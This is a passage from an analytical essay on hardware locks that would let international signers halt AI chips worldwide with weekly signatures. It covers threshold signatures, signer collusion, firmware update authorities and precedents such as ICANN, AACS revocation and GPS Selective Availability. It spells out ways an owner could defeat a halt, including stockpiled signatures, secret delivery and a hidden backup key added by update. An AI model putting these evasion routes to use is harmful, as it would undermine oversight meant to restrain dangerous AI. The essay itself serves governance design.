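Chips with the same keys and the same week number run the same calculation, so any set of signatures works on all of them or on none.

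One signal can cover every chip only if all the chips have the same keys. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. That is sensible for individual licences, but in Buterin's scheme it would let the signers approve one batch and not another. If a defence ministry had bought an entire batch, the signers could exempt the ministry. Using the same three keys everywhere avoids this, but a thief who obtained all three could unlock every chip.

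### Clocks and counters

Without a nonce, the chip needs a clock or counter to reject old signatures. It receives only the data its owner sends, so it cannot rely on outside information about the date.

A clock inside the chip works only if the owner cannot stop it or set it back. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes a proposed tamper-resistant processor for guarding AI chips and specifies a real-time clock protected by tamper detection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also lists accurate timekeeping as a requirement for any guarantee that depends on time.

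The clock must keep running while the chip is in storage or on a ship, so it needs a battery. If the battery dies, someone has to set the clock again. Anyone who can set a single chip's clock can exempt that chip by entering the wrong date.

A chip doesn't need to know the date if it keeps a counter that only goes up. It records the highest week number it has accepted, rejects that number and all lower ones, and allows a week's worth of operations for each new number. It can store the count in fuses that it can burn but not restore. In his 2024 paper, Petrie suggests using fuses to record used licences, but says current chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. At one bit per week, five years would need 260. A new chip could have more, and one variant of Petrie's 2025 design allows 2,000 bits per block for daily licences.

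Counters cause trouble when a chip restarts. If the power fails on Tuesday and the chip loses its remaining allowance, it will reject that week's signatures as already used and stay off until the next set arrives. The signers could sign every day to shorten the wait, but that would use more than 1,800 bits over five years.

Stockpiling is a more serious problem. A defence ministry could store 50,000 new chips in a warehouse for 40 weeks and save each week's public signatures. When a halt begins, it could give the chips the saved signatures one after another and run them for 40 weeks. Petrie would prevent owners from stockpiling licences by making them prove that they have used their old ones before they get more. That would not work here because signers who send the same signatures to everyone cannot refuse new ones to a particular owner.

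A chip with both a clock and a counter would be harder to cheat. It would accept only the current week's signatures, and the counter would reveal if someone had set the clock back to before the last accepted week. To use a stockpile, the ministry would also have to stop or reset the clocks on its stored chips.

### Signing a list of every nonce

The signers might try to keep the nonces and still issue a single permission. Each week they would collect a nonce from every chip, put the nonces in one list and sign it. A chip would run if its own nonce was on the signed list. The chip would not need a clock, because an old list would not contain its latest nonce.

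The amount of data would be manageable. A million chips with 1,000 security blocks each would produce 16 gigabytes of nonces a week. The signers could combine these in a hash tree, which reduces a long list to one short hash, and sign only that hash. Each block would then need about 30 other hashes to check that its nonce was included.

Whoever compiles the list can leave entries out. The signers could target a company by omitting its nonces and blame a network fault. During a halt, they could also sign a list that contained only the defence ministry's nonces. This would be a safer way to cheat than secretly signing a week number, because a leaked copy of the list would be useless to everyone else.

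Publishing the list would let owners check whether their nonces were on it. If owners could submit nonces anonymously, the signers could not easily target a company, because they would not know which nonces belonged to it. Neither measure would prevent an exemption, because a favoured ministry could tell the signers which nonces were its own, and the signers could then withhold that week's list. A single signature is therefore all-or-nothing only if the signed message leaves the signers no choice about whom to include.

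### Secret signatures and proof of publication

A week number leaves no such choice, but the signers could still exempt a defence ministry by secretly giving it the signatures during a halt. In Petrie's main design, three signatures would typically total less than 200 bytes, which would fit on a sheet of paper.

Secretly delivering the signatures would be risky, since a leak would restart every other chip for that week. All three bodies would also have to cooperate, and a one-year halt would require 52 secret deliveries. But a ministry that already runs classified data centres could probably keep the secret, and would have a strong reason to.

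Buterin suggests that the chips could require proof that the signatures are public, in the form of "a zero-knowledge proof that they were published on a blockchain". A blockchain is a public record that many computers store and extend in batches called blocks. Each block includes a hash of the previous one, so anyone with a copy can detect a change to an old entry.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a person could prove that their government-issued identity card shows they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth.

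Some zero-knowledge proofs are short and quick to check, even when the statement involves a large amount of data, so a chip could check one without downloading the blockchain. Their secrecy matters less here, because the signatures are supposed to be public.

Buterin does not explain how the check would work, but roughly, the three bodies would sign the week number and post their signatures on the blockchain. Validators, the computers that maintain the blockchain, would approve the block containing the signatures. Anyone could then produce a proof that an approved block contains three valid signatures for that week, and the chip would run only if it received both the signatures and the proof. To help the ministry, the signers would have to publish the signatures, which every other owner could then copy.

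The proof has to show that the signatures are on the blockchain in readable form. Otherwise, the signers could post an encrypted copy and give the ministry the key.

They might also create a false record. The chip has no internet connection of its own, so the ministry could send it a proof about a block that the public has never seen. The signers would need validators to help make that block. On Ethereum, which Buterin co-founded, validators with two-thirds of the money pledged to the network must approve a block before it is final. Recruiting that many in secret would be far harder than persuading three international bodies. A smaller blockchain, or one run by a few governments, would offer much less protection.

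A blockchain's validators and rules change over time, and a chip that could not follow those changes would eventually reject genuine proofs. But a manufacturer that could update chips to follow the changes could also use an update to exempt the ministry's chips.

Publishing the signatures might also remove the need for a clock, though neither Buterin nor Petrie proposes this. Each chip could generate a nonce, which its owner would post on the blockchain. The chip would then require proof that the signers had published a new week's signatures after its nonce appeared. Old or stockpiled signatures would fail because they came before the nonce. The signers would never handle the nonces, so they could not leave any out. Validators could try to block a particular owner's nonces, but many of them would have to keep doing so until the owner's chips ran out of allowance.

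### From proposal to working chips

Neither Buterin's post nor Petrie's two papers describe a prototype. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a team could produce a firmware proof of concept in about three months and a more robust version in six. Based on public documents, the H100 appeared to him to have the main security features this would need. A version that checked a shared week number would need much the same features, plus a trustworthy clock or enough fuses. Checking a proof of publication would be a larger addition, because it is more complicated than checking a signature and might not fit in a circuit as small as Petrie's security blocks.

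Petrie's main design also uses a signature scheme that a large quantum computer could break, although he recommends adding blocks that use other methods. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January. If that rule applied to chip locks and the standard lock used only the older scheme, the defence department would have a legitimate reason to order chips without that lock.

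Even a perfect lock could not cut the world's compute by 90 per cent until locked chips provided at least 90 per cent of it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips. If all of these stayed in use without a lock, new locked chips would have to provide nine times as much compute as the existing chips for a 90 per cent cut, and 99 times as much for a 99 per cent cut. If total compute doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, locked chips would provide 90 per cent of the total after about 3.3 years and 99 per cent after about 6.6.

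Designing and manufacturing a hardware lock would first take two to four years, according to Petrie's 2024 paper. That brings the total to five to seven years before a halt could reach even the lower end of Buterin's range. Nearly two years ago, Buterin wrote that he was planning for a world in which the danger might be five years away. A firmware update could cover existing chips much sooner, but it would be easier to defeat.

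## Who would hold the keys, and what could they still do?

Buterin's three signers create two opposite risks. If one signer lost its key, the covered chips would stop within a week. If all three wanted to help a defence ministry, they could sign in secret. Dividing signing power among more holders can reduce both risks, but with a fixed number of holders, reducing one increases the other.

### Splitting a key

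A cryptographic threshold scheme requires at least *k* of *n* key holders to act together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known way to split a secret like this in 1979. It relies on the need for two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7, the private key from the small RSA example earlier, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic works like a clock with positions numbered 0 to 10, so counting past 10 returns to 0. Whoever splits the secret picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line 7 + 3*x*. Holder 1 receives the value at *x* = 1, which is 10. At *x* = 2 the value is 13, which wraps around to 2, so holder 2 receives 2. At *x* = 3 the value is 16, so holder 3 receives 5.

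If holders 1 and 2 compare their numbers, they can see that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which equals 3 on this clock. Going back one step means subtracting 3 from 10, which gives the secret, 7. Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 10. The slope could be any of the 11 numbers, and each would give a different secret, so one share reveals nothing about the secret.

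Three points determine a parabola, so if each holder has one point on it, three holders are needed to recover the secret. For a threshold of *k* holders, the formula is *s* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹, where *s* is the secret and the coefficients *a*₁ to *a*ₖ₋₁ are random.

Shamir's method protects a key in storage, but the holders have to combine their shares on one computer to use it. Whoever controls that computer could copy the whole key and sign alone from then on.

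### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures avoid this problem. Each holder uses a share to produce part of a signature, and anyone can combine the parts.

In the RSA example, the signer computed 4⁷ and took the remainder after dividing by 33, which gave 16. Three holders could split the exponent 7 into 2, 4 and 1. The first computes 4², which is 16. The second computes 4⁴, which leaves 25 after division by 33, and the third computes 4¹, which is 4. Multiplying 16, 25 and 4 gives 1,600, which leaves 16 after division by 33, the same signature as before, although nobody used 7. Real schemes choose the pieces at random from an enormous range, and versions that need only some of the holders combine this idea with Shamir's.

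The holders should also create the key together. If one machine generates it and hands out the pieces, the machine's operator could keep a copy.

Buterin's "3/3 signatures" could mean either a threshold signature or three separate signatures under three keys. With a threshold signature, the chip stores one public key and makes one check. The holders can also transfer their power to a new group without changing the chip, by issuing new shares of the same private key. But the old shares still work together, so former holders who secretly kept enough of them could go on signing.

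Separate signatures take up more space and make it harder to replace a signer, but they have two advantages for a control that should not exempt anyone. First, they show who signed, so if a ministry's secret permission leaked, the public would know which bodies had issued it. An ordinary threshold signature looks the same whoever took part. Second, each body can use a different type of mathematics, so a forger would have to break all three. With a threshold signature, a forger who broke the mathematics would not need any of the shares.

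### How many signers

Suppose each of three signers independently fails to sign in 1 per cent of weeks, or about once every two years. A 3-of-3 rule, which needs all three signatures, would therefore fail in about 3 per cent of weeks (1 − 0.99³). The chance of at least one stop in a year would be about 79 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶), which few data centres would accept.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chips stop only if at least two signers fail in the same week. That happens in about 0.03 per cent of weeks, which lowers the chance of a stop during the year to about 1.5 per cent. But two signers could then collude to issue a secret permission without the third.

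The table extends the calculation to five signers. Its last column is based on the purely illustrative assumption that each signer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to help a ministry cheat.

| Rule | Chance of an accidental stop in a year | Refusals needed for a halt | Signers needed for a secret permission | Chance that enough would collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1.5% | 2 | 2 | 2.8% |
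| 3-of-3 | 79% | 1 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.05% | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 5% | 2 | 4 | 0.05% |
| 5-of-5 | 93% | 1 | 5 | 0.001% |

On these assumptions, a 4-of-5 rule is better than Buterin's 3-of-3 rule at preventing both accidental stops and collusion, but a halt needs two refusals instead of one. Someone who expects governments to put heavy pressure on the signers to keep the chips running might still prefer a rule that lets a single signer halt the chips.

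A 3-of-3 scheme would also be more reliable if each week's signatures let a chip run for two weeks, because the chips would then stop only after two failed weeks in a row. The chance of that happening during a year is about 4 per cent, but a deliberate halt would take up to a week longer to take effect.

These figures change a great deal if failures are correlated. If the three signers used the same cloud provider and always failed together, the annual chance of a stop would be 41 per cent under both the 2-of-3 and 3-of-3 rules. If a common fault stopped all three in only one week out of 500, and separate faults made up the rest of each signer's 1 per cent weekly risk, the annual risk under 2-of-3 would still rise from 1.5 to about 11 per cent. The risk under 3-of-3 would fall slightly, to 74 per cent.

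The same pressure can also lead several signers to collude. Five signers that get most of their money from the same government may give little more protection than one. Choosing signers with different funders, jurisdictions and suppliers probably matters more than adding a sixth or seventh.

### What a threshold leaves in place

Suppose five bodies issued licences for each device, and every licence needed signatures from four of them. During a halt, any four could renew the defence ministry's licences and let everyone else's lapse. In normal times, any two could shut down a company they disliked by refusing to sign its licences. Requiring all five signatures would make the exemption harder to arrange, but it would let any one body shut down a company on its own.

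A threshold therefore spreads the power to exempt among more keyholders but does not remove it. Only the form of the signed message can remove it, as Buterin's week number does, and the chips would still need proof that the message was published to rule out secret delivery.

### The power to change the rules

All of this assumes that the chips keep running the same check. An update authority can replace the check, so updates are the main remaining way to add an exemption. Chip manufacturers normally sign the firmware for their own products. If Nvidia kept the power to sign the lock's firmware, a government could bypass the international signers by pressuring one American company to sign a version with an exemption.

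An update can create an exemption without naming a chip. Consider this change to the weekly check:

```
if signatures are valid for this week under keys 1, 2 and 3
   or one signature is valid for this week under key 4:
    run until the week ends
```

Every chip would run this same rule, but during a halt, whoever held key 4 could sign each week's number and give the signature only to the ministry. The update authority could reasonably describe key 4 as a backup in case a signer failed, which is a real concern given the 79 per cent figure.

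In *flexHEG*, a talk about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, David Dalrymple (2025), who researches AI safety and mathematically verified software, proposed criteria for chips with changeable rules. He said the chip's owner should be able to trust it not to leak or alter data, whatever updates come later. In his view, the authority should be able to block certain computations even if a foreign government secretly helps the owner, and a chip that someone physically attacks should stop working permanently.

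Dalrymple also wants owners to know that the chip will restrict their work only under openly disclosed policies. The authority should have no "secret lever" for shutting down a particular operation. It should be able to change policies quickly, perhaps every ten minutes, to respond to an AI emergency. It should also be able to change the procedure for making changes, so that one country or a small group could start the system and admit others later without making new chips. This requires what he calls "a quorum to change the quorum". Some updates should permanently narrow what later updates can do, which would let the authority make promises it could not take back.

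The ban on secret levers mainly protects owners against hidden targeting. An authority could still openly publish a policy that exempts every chip in a list of military data centres. Dalrymple would also let policies include some confidential data for evaluating AI systems. Keeping the data secret is sensible, because a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to pass them, but outsiders would have trouble ruling out an exemption hidden in that data.

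His idea of permanent limits could do more. The authority could permanently give up the power to make rules based on a chip's serial number, location or owner. It would also have to give up the power to add new keys, or the key 4 trick would still work. Each permanent limit also removes a possible repair. If a signer's key were stolen after the authority had given up the power to replace keys, the only remedy might be new chips.

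Less drastic protections are publication, delay and higher thresholds for rule changes. Publication lets rivals and independent experts look for a suspicious fourth key, but they need the complete code and enough time to understand it. The chip also has to reject any update that comes without proof that it is public. Otherwise, the authority could publish one version and send the ministry another.

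A delay provides that time. For example, a chip could wait 90 days after an update is published before installing it. But the delay helps only if somebody can respond. Under a 3-of-3 rule, any signer that objected could stop the covered chips by refusing to sign the weekly permission until the others withdrew the change. That is a powerful threat, although a signer might hesitate to shut down hospitals' AI systems over a disputed line of code.

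A long delay conflicts with Dalrymple's ten-minute updates. He needs speed because his emergency response is a new policy, while Buterin's signers can start a halt just by not signing. Buterin's scheme could therefore combine a fast halt with slow rule changes. The delay would still be a problem for urgent security repairs, because attackers could read the published repair, work out the flaw and exploit it for 90 days. Dalrymple argues that mathematical proofs can eliminate exploitable software bugs, citing a US defence research programme that ran from 2013 to 2017. A small lock whose software was proven free of such bugs should need few urgent repairs, but the proof would not protect against physical attacks, which he considers a harder problem.

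Higher thresholds suit rule changes better than weekly permissions. Five bodies might sign permissions under a 4-of-5 rule but require all five to approve an update. If one is unavailable this week, it can approve the update next week, and no chip stops in the meantime. However, one permanently destroyed key would prevent every later update. Replacing a signer must also require all five, because otherwise four could replace the fifth with a more agreeable body and then change whatever they liked.

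### Pressure to replace signatures

The cryptographic weaknesses discovered in late 2026 make it harder to justify a lock that can never be changed. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately, and both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026).

The official advice is also to hurry. In its June 2026 memorandum *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography*, the White House told federal agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. On 3 December NIST urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the change. It also plans to retire the older standards sooner, according to Soghoian.

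Chips are a particular difficulty. In new guidance summarised in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware "roots of trust" may be difficult or impossible to update after a device is bought. A root of trust is the built-in code and keys that a device relies on to check everything else, and a chip lock would be one. The NSA advises buyers to choose quantum-resistant versions from the start and to leave spare memory and processing power for later replacements.

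Neither the agencies nor the companies have named the weakened algorithms. Garrett (2026) quotes a list of methods that the NSA wants system owners to look for in *What do we do with keys?*. The list includes "pairing-based cryptography" and most elliptic curves, which are the basis of many short signatures. Garrett infers that P-256, a very common curve, is probably weaker than experts had thought, but he stresses that he is not a cryptographer and that being on the list does not prove a method insecure.

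BLS, one of the most convenient threshold signature schemes, depends on pairings, and Ethereum's validators also sign with it. If pairings turned out to be weak, an attacker might be able to forge both a threshold permission and the evidence that it was public.

The NSA (2024) has approved ML-DSA as the replacement for general use. At the strength the agency requires, each signature takes 4,627 bytes, so three would need nearly 14 kilobytes, compared with less than 200 bytes in Petrie's design. That is a trivial download, but the circuit that checks the signatures would have to be larger. Threshold versions of ML-DSA are also newer and more complicated than those of RSA.

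A signer that acts only once a week could use hash-based signatures. Their security depends only on the difficulty of reversing a hash function, which cryptographers regard as one of their safest assumptions. In some versions each key can sign only a limited number of messages, but a key with 1,024 signatures would last almost 20 years at one a week, probably longer than the chip. A lock could permanently contain three such keys, one for each signer, and have much less need for an update authority. The signers would have to keep careful records of which one-time parts of their keys they had used, because signing two different messages with the same part could let someone forge a third.

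The government is already talking to the companies that would have to build these controls. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, issued by the White House cyber office and two security agencies, describes an effort that brings AI developers together with chip designers and manufacturers. New update systems from this work could make chips safer, but they would raise the same problem of who controls the updates.

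### The internet's root key

People already share control of a key that much of the world relies on. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. The root zone, at the top of this system, lists endings such as .org and .ru and shows where to find the computers responsible for each. DNSSEC, a security extension, adds digital signatures that let computers detect forged answers. ICANN, a nonprofit organisation in California, manages the root key on which all of those signatures ultimately depend.

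ICANN normally uses the root key four times a year, in ceremonies at two secure sites in California and Virginia. According to Branscombe's *Key change* (2026), most internet users are unlikely ever to notice the process. Seven volunteers from the internet community are assigned to each site, and at least three must take part to activate the device that holds the key. Another seven hold parts of a key that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to restore the backups. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies online and publishes the scripts. The ceremonies require a quorum but don't use a threshold signature, because the device contains the whole root key.

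At each ceremony, the volunteers help ICANN approve the working keys that Verisign, an American company, will use to sign the root zone over the following three months. They can therefore delay signing for the whole internet, but they cannot use their cards to remove one country, because they do not choose what goes into the zone.

The 2020 pandemic left volunteers around the world unable to travel, a correlated failure that the simple arithmetic leaves out. Some sent ICANN staff the keys to the boxes that held their cards, and took part remotely. ICANN also approved nine months of working keys in one ceremony. Both steps were reasonable for the internet, but similar ones would weaken a chip lock. Staff would temporarily hold the power that the quorum was supposed to divide, and anyone who copied nine months of permissions could use them to run chips during a halt.

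ICANN changes the root key slowly. It published the current key in January 2025 and began signing with it 21 months later, on 11 October 2026. *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, from IANA, the ICANN department that manages the root zone, explains that many systems automatically accept a new key after seeing it in the zone, signed by the old key, for a set period. The standard period is 30 days. A chip lock could use the same method so that nobody could add a key overnight.

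ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. The October change mostly went smoothly, but Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes a report of mail servers failing on older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, and a home router whose firmware recognised only the old key. A data centre full of AI chips that recognised only the old key would have stopped.

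Domain Brief also reports a plan to create a root key in 2027 that uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm, and to retire the RSA key in 2029. DNSSEC supports ECDSA on two curves, P-256 and P-384. If Garrett is right about P-256, the choice of curve has become more important since ICANN made the plan. A large quantum computer could break ECDSA on either curve.

### Russia's domains and Russia's banks

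On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ukraine's digital minister asked ICANN for "strict sanctions" on Russia's part of the domain name system (Fedorov, 2022). He wanted ICANN to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф and the old Soviet ending .su, according to The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine’s demand*.

Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused within days, replying that agreed global policies did not let ICANN take "unilateral action to disconnect these domains" (quoted in *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains*, internetnews.me, 2022). He added that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" (quoted in *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*, Domain Incite).

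Marby also wrote that no single actor could control the internet or shut it down. That is true of the internet as a whole, and Russian networks could have kept using their own copy of the root zone. But the zone has a separate entry for each country, so ICANN and Verisign could have deleted Russia's and signed the shortened zone, which DNSSEC would have treated as genuine. Russia's protection came from ICANN's policy and from ICANN's interest in keeping the trust of governments that might otherwise set up a rival root.

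Russia's banks had less protection. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between more than 11,000 financial institutions. In March 2022 the European Union ordered it to disconnect seven Russian banks, and SWIFT complied because it must obey EU law. The EU initially left out Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and Gazprombank, mainly because European countries used them to pay for Russian energy. It added Sberbank in June.

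SWIFT could carry out the order because it can disconnect each bank separately. ICANN had a comparable technical ability, but it faced a request instead of a legal order, and its own policies required it to refuse. An international body that signed chip permissions could come under either kind of pressure. If it issued per-device licences, a court or government in its home country could order it to cut off seven named companies. If it could sign only a week number, the same government could at most order it to stop signing for everyone, including the government's own data centres.

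## Does a signal sent to everyone treat everyone alike?

A government that made Buterin's signers stop would also stop its own chips, because every chip needs the same weekly signatures. But sending everyone the same message does not always affect every device equally. Film studios and the US military have each controlled huge numbers of devices through a single broadcast and still chosen which ones could use it fully, because the devices held different keys.

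### Broadcast encryption

A satellite television company sends the same signal to every house but wants only its subscribers to watch. If all the decoders share one key, the company cannot cut off a customer who stops paying without replacing everyone else's key. If each decoder has its own key, it has to encrypt each programme's key separately for every subscriber, which could mean a million copies.

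Fiat and Naor's *Broadcast Encryption* (1993) described more efficient methods. A broadcaster could send a secret to any chosen subset of users, and up to *k* excluded users could not recover it even by pooling their keys. The length of the broadcast did not depend on the size of the subset, but the broadcaster had to choose *k* in advance.

Naor, Naor and Lotspiech removed that limit in their 2001 paper *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*. They designed two methods for devices that cannot store information from earlier messages, such as disc players. Both methods arrange the devices like a knockout tournament bracket. With eight devices, the bottom row has eight single devices, the next has four pairs, the next has two groups of four, and the top is the whole set.

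In the "complete subtree" method, each of these 15 positions has its own key, and a device holds the four keys on the path from its position to the top of the tree. To exclude device 3, the broadcaster encrypts the programme key three times: once for devices 1 and 2, once for device 4, and once for devices 5 to 8. Every device except number 3 can decrypt exactly one of these encrypted copies. Excluding *r* devices out of *N* takes at most *r* log₂(*N*/*r*) copies, or about 10,000 for 1,000 devices out of a million.

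The "subset difference" method needs fewer entries because it has keys for groups such as "all eight except device 3", so excluding device 3 takes one entry. Excluding *r* devices takes at most 2*r* − 1 entries, or 1,999 for 1,000 devices out of a million. Simulations by Naor and colleagues suggest an average of about 1,250. At 16 bytes each, 1,999 encrypted keys would take about 32 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph.

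Each device belongs to far too many of these groups to store a key for each, so it stores a smaller set of labels and calculates the keys from them. The calculation works only down the tree, from a branch to the smaller branches inside it, and a device receives labels only for branches beside its own path. Device 5 can therefore calculate the key for "all eight except device 3", but device 3 cannot. With about a million devices, each one needs 211 labels, compared with 21 keys under the simpler method.

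Either method can also spare a few devices and exclude the rest. A broadcaster would need at most 1,000 entries to reach only 1,000 devices out of a million, and far fewer if the devices were next to each other in the tree. Naor and colleagues point out that their methods can efficiently revoke large groups, such as every device from one manufacturer. If a defence ministry's 65,536 chips filled one branch, a single entry could keep them running through a halt. Even the most awkward selection, every second device out of a million, would take only about 8 megabytes under the complete subtree method.

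A chip lock that used broadcast encryption could exempt some chips through a public message sent to every chip. The message would have to list the branches it covered, but outsiders would need the sales records to find out who owned the chips in those branches.

### Revoking Blu-ray players

AACS, the copy protection on Blu-ray discs, uses the subset difference method. Its specification, *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), published by the licensing organisation AACS LA, lists "revocation of individual compromised devices' keys" among its aims. Each disc carries a block of encrypted entries, and a player uses its own keys to open one of them and unlock the film. If someone extracts a player's keys and uses them to copy films, AACS LA can exclude that player from the blocks on future discs, but not from those on discs already sold.

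Whether AACS LA could revoke a single player depended on how it had distributed the keys. According to a spokesman quoted by the technology news site CDRinfo, each hardware player had its own set, so the organisation could disable one without affecting any other. But copies of a PC program such as WinDVD shared their keys. EFF, a digital rights group, quoted a journalist who called revoking software a "blunt instrument" because it affected everyone who used the program, whether or not they had copied anything.

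Hackers attacked the software players first. They had begun to crack individual discs by December 2006, and a player's key appeared online about two months later. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) points out that blacklisting the software immediately would have stopped law-abiding customers from playing new discs. AACS LA instead had the manufacturers issue online updates with new keys. Its licence agreement also entitled manufacturers to 90 days' notice before AACS LA blacklisted their keys. The first discs to exclude the stolen keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007.

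The new protection failed five days before that date, when SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, released an update that could copy the new discs. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently taken a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had blacklisted the others. AACS LA could identify the player by examining SlySoft's program, but it would then have to wait another 90 days. An attacker with several secret keys could release them one at a time and stay ahead indefinitely. Slow updates remained a weakness in a later version of AACS. Researchers extracted its keys on an out-of-date computer that the playback software still accepted (SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*).

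Revocation would be faster for AI chips that needed a new permission every week, because nobody would have to manufacture and ship discs. A successful attack would also do less damage, because a state that unlocks its own chips gains only the compute from those chips, while one person who copies a film can share it with the whole world.

Finding the culprit would be harder, though. SlySoft sold its program openly, so AACS LA could examine it, but a ministry could run cracked chips in a classified data centre. If the ministry had disabled the check completely, revocation messages would have no effect on its chips. The power to revoke individual chips would therefore constrain capable states less than owners who had left the check intact.

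### GPS Selective Availability

For ten years the US military deliberately made the Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate for civilians. GPS satellites broadcast the time and their positions, and a receiver calculates its own position from small differences in the signals' arrival times. From 25 March 1990 the satellites altered the clock signals and the orbital data, a practice known as Selective Availability. The US government's *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A* puts the errors at around 100 metres. The alterations followed a code, and the US military and other authorised users could remove them. These users could also receive a separate, encrypted signal accurate to within 20 metres.

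Everyone using a commercial receiver received the same degraded GPS signal, from Alaskan fishermen to foreign soldiers. The military could exempt anyone by authorising them. But it could not limit the degradation to one region, according to the official *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability*, so it could not target one country without degrading GPS for civilians everywhere.

The exemption soon proved too narrow. In September 1990, as American forces gathered for the Gulf War, the military switched off the degradation for everyone, including any Iraqi unit with a receiver. Many American soldiers were using commercial receivers, some sent by their families, which could not remove the errors (*GPS in Peace and War*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1996). The defence department itself bought more than 10,000 commercial sets during the war, according to the National Academies'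 *The Global Positioning System* (1995). It resumed the degradation in July 1991. A defence ministry that depended on ordinary commercial AI chips would have a similar reason to want a halt lifted for everyone.

The degradation was also easy to correct, because receivers in the same area had nearly the same error. In differential GPS, a station at a known location compares its true position with the one GPS gives and broadcasts the difference. By 1996 some of these services were accurate to within five metres, better than the military's encrypted signal. The US Coast Guard ran one and the Federal Aviation Administration was building another, so two government agencies were spending money to remove errors that a third had added. Air & Space Forces Magazine also describes a RAND study which found that basic GPS could make a Scud-type missile 20 to 25 per cent more accurate, and that removing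 the degradation would barely change that figure.

In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) announced that the degradation would end at midnight on 1 May. Operators ended it by setting a value on the satellites to zero. The existing satellites, and new ones already built, kept the ability to degrade the signal. The government said it had no intention of using it again, but a later president could have restored the degradation with a command.

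The defence department made the decision much harder to reverse in September 2007, when it said it would stop buying satellites with Selective Availability. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007) explains that this was meant to remove "a source of uncertainty" for civilian users. Those users could measure that the errors had stopped in 2000, but they could not tell from the signal whether a satellite still had the feature.

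Replacing the satellites has taken a long time. GPS III is the first generation without the feature, and the last of its ten satellites reached orbit in April 2026 (MeriTalk, *Space Force Launches Final GPS III Satellite*). The active constellation then had 32 satellites (U.S. Department of War, *Space Force Delivers Final GPS III Satellite to Orbit*, 2026), so at least 22 were older models more than 18 years after the decision.

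The United States gave up Selective Availability only once it had a more targeted alternative. When Clinton announced the decision, he said the country had shown it could "selectively deny" GPS in a particular region. Jamming is one way to do this, since GPS signals are very weak. Tests in the 1990s found that a one-watt jammer could disrupt a commercial receiver 22 kilometres away. American forces can keep using their own signal, which is harder to jam.

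This is still official policy. The White House's *Memorandum on Space Policy Directive 7* (2021) directs the government to improve its ability to deny hostile users access to GPS without "unduly disrupting" civilians outside the area of operations. The next generation of satellites will add a high-power military signal that operators can aim at a chosen area, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Global Positioning System*. Since the military stopped degrading the signal, then, it has become better able to exempt its own forces and target others. The episode suggests that a government will remove a control from its hardware when it has a good substitute, but it is weak evidence that a government would give up selective enforcement altogether.

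### Removing an authority from every browser

Browser makers can single out a company with an update that works identically on every user's computer. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed statement that the site belongs to the bank. Organisations called certificate authorities sign these statements, and each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities. If the browser maker removes an authority from the list, all of that authority's certificates stop working in the browser.

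In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Someone used one to intercept Google traffic from users in Iran. The attack became public at the end of August, and within days the main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, though Mozilla, which makes Firefox, at first exempted those issued under the Dutch government's authority because the government had vouched for them. The government withdrew that assurance a few days later, and Mozilla ended the exemption. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

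Symantec was much larger. Google estimated that it had issued more than 30 per cent of the web's valid certificates in early 2015. In March 2017 Google's engineers proposed withdrawing trust in stages, because Symantec had failed to supervise partners that issued certificates in its name. Google's Chrome browser completed the withdrawal in October 2018, about 19 months later. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, and website owners had had time to replace their certificates. Mozilla postponed its final step because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular sites still had not replaced theirs. Google also exempted a few separately run certificate authorities that depended on Symantec's, including its own and Apple's.

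The two cases differed in conduct as well as size. DigiNotar had lost control of its systems to an attacker and kept quiet about it, while Symantec's failures were mainly poor supervision. But removing Symantec overnight would have broken a large part of the web, which gave it some protection that DigiNotar lacked. Signers who could revoke individual AI chips might likewise cut off a small laboratory in a day but hesitate for months over a cloud company whose chips served hospitals and banks.

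### Conditions for an even-handed broadcast

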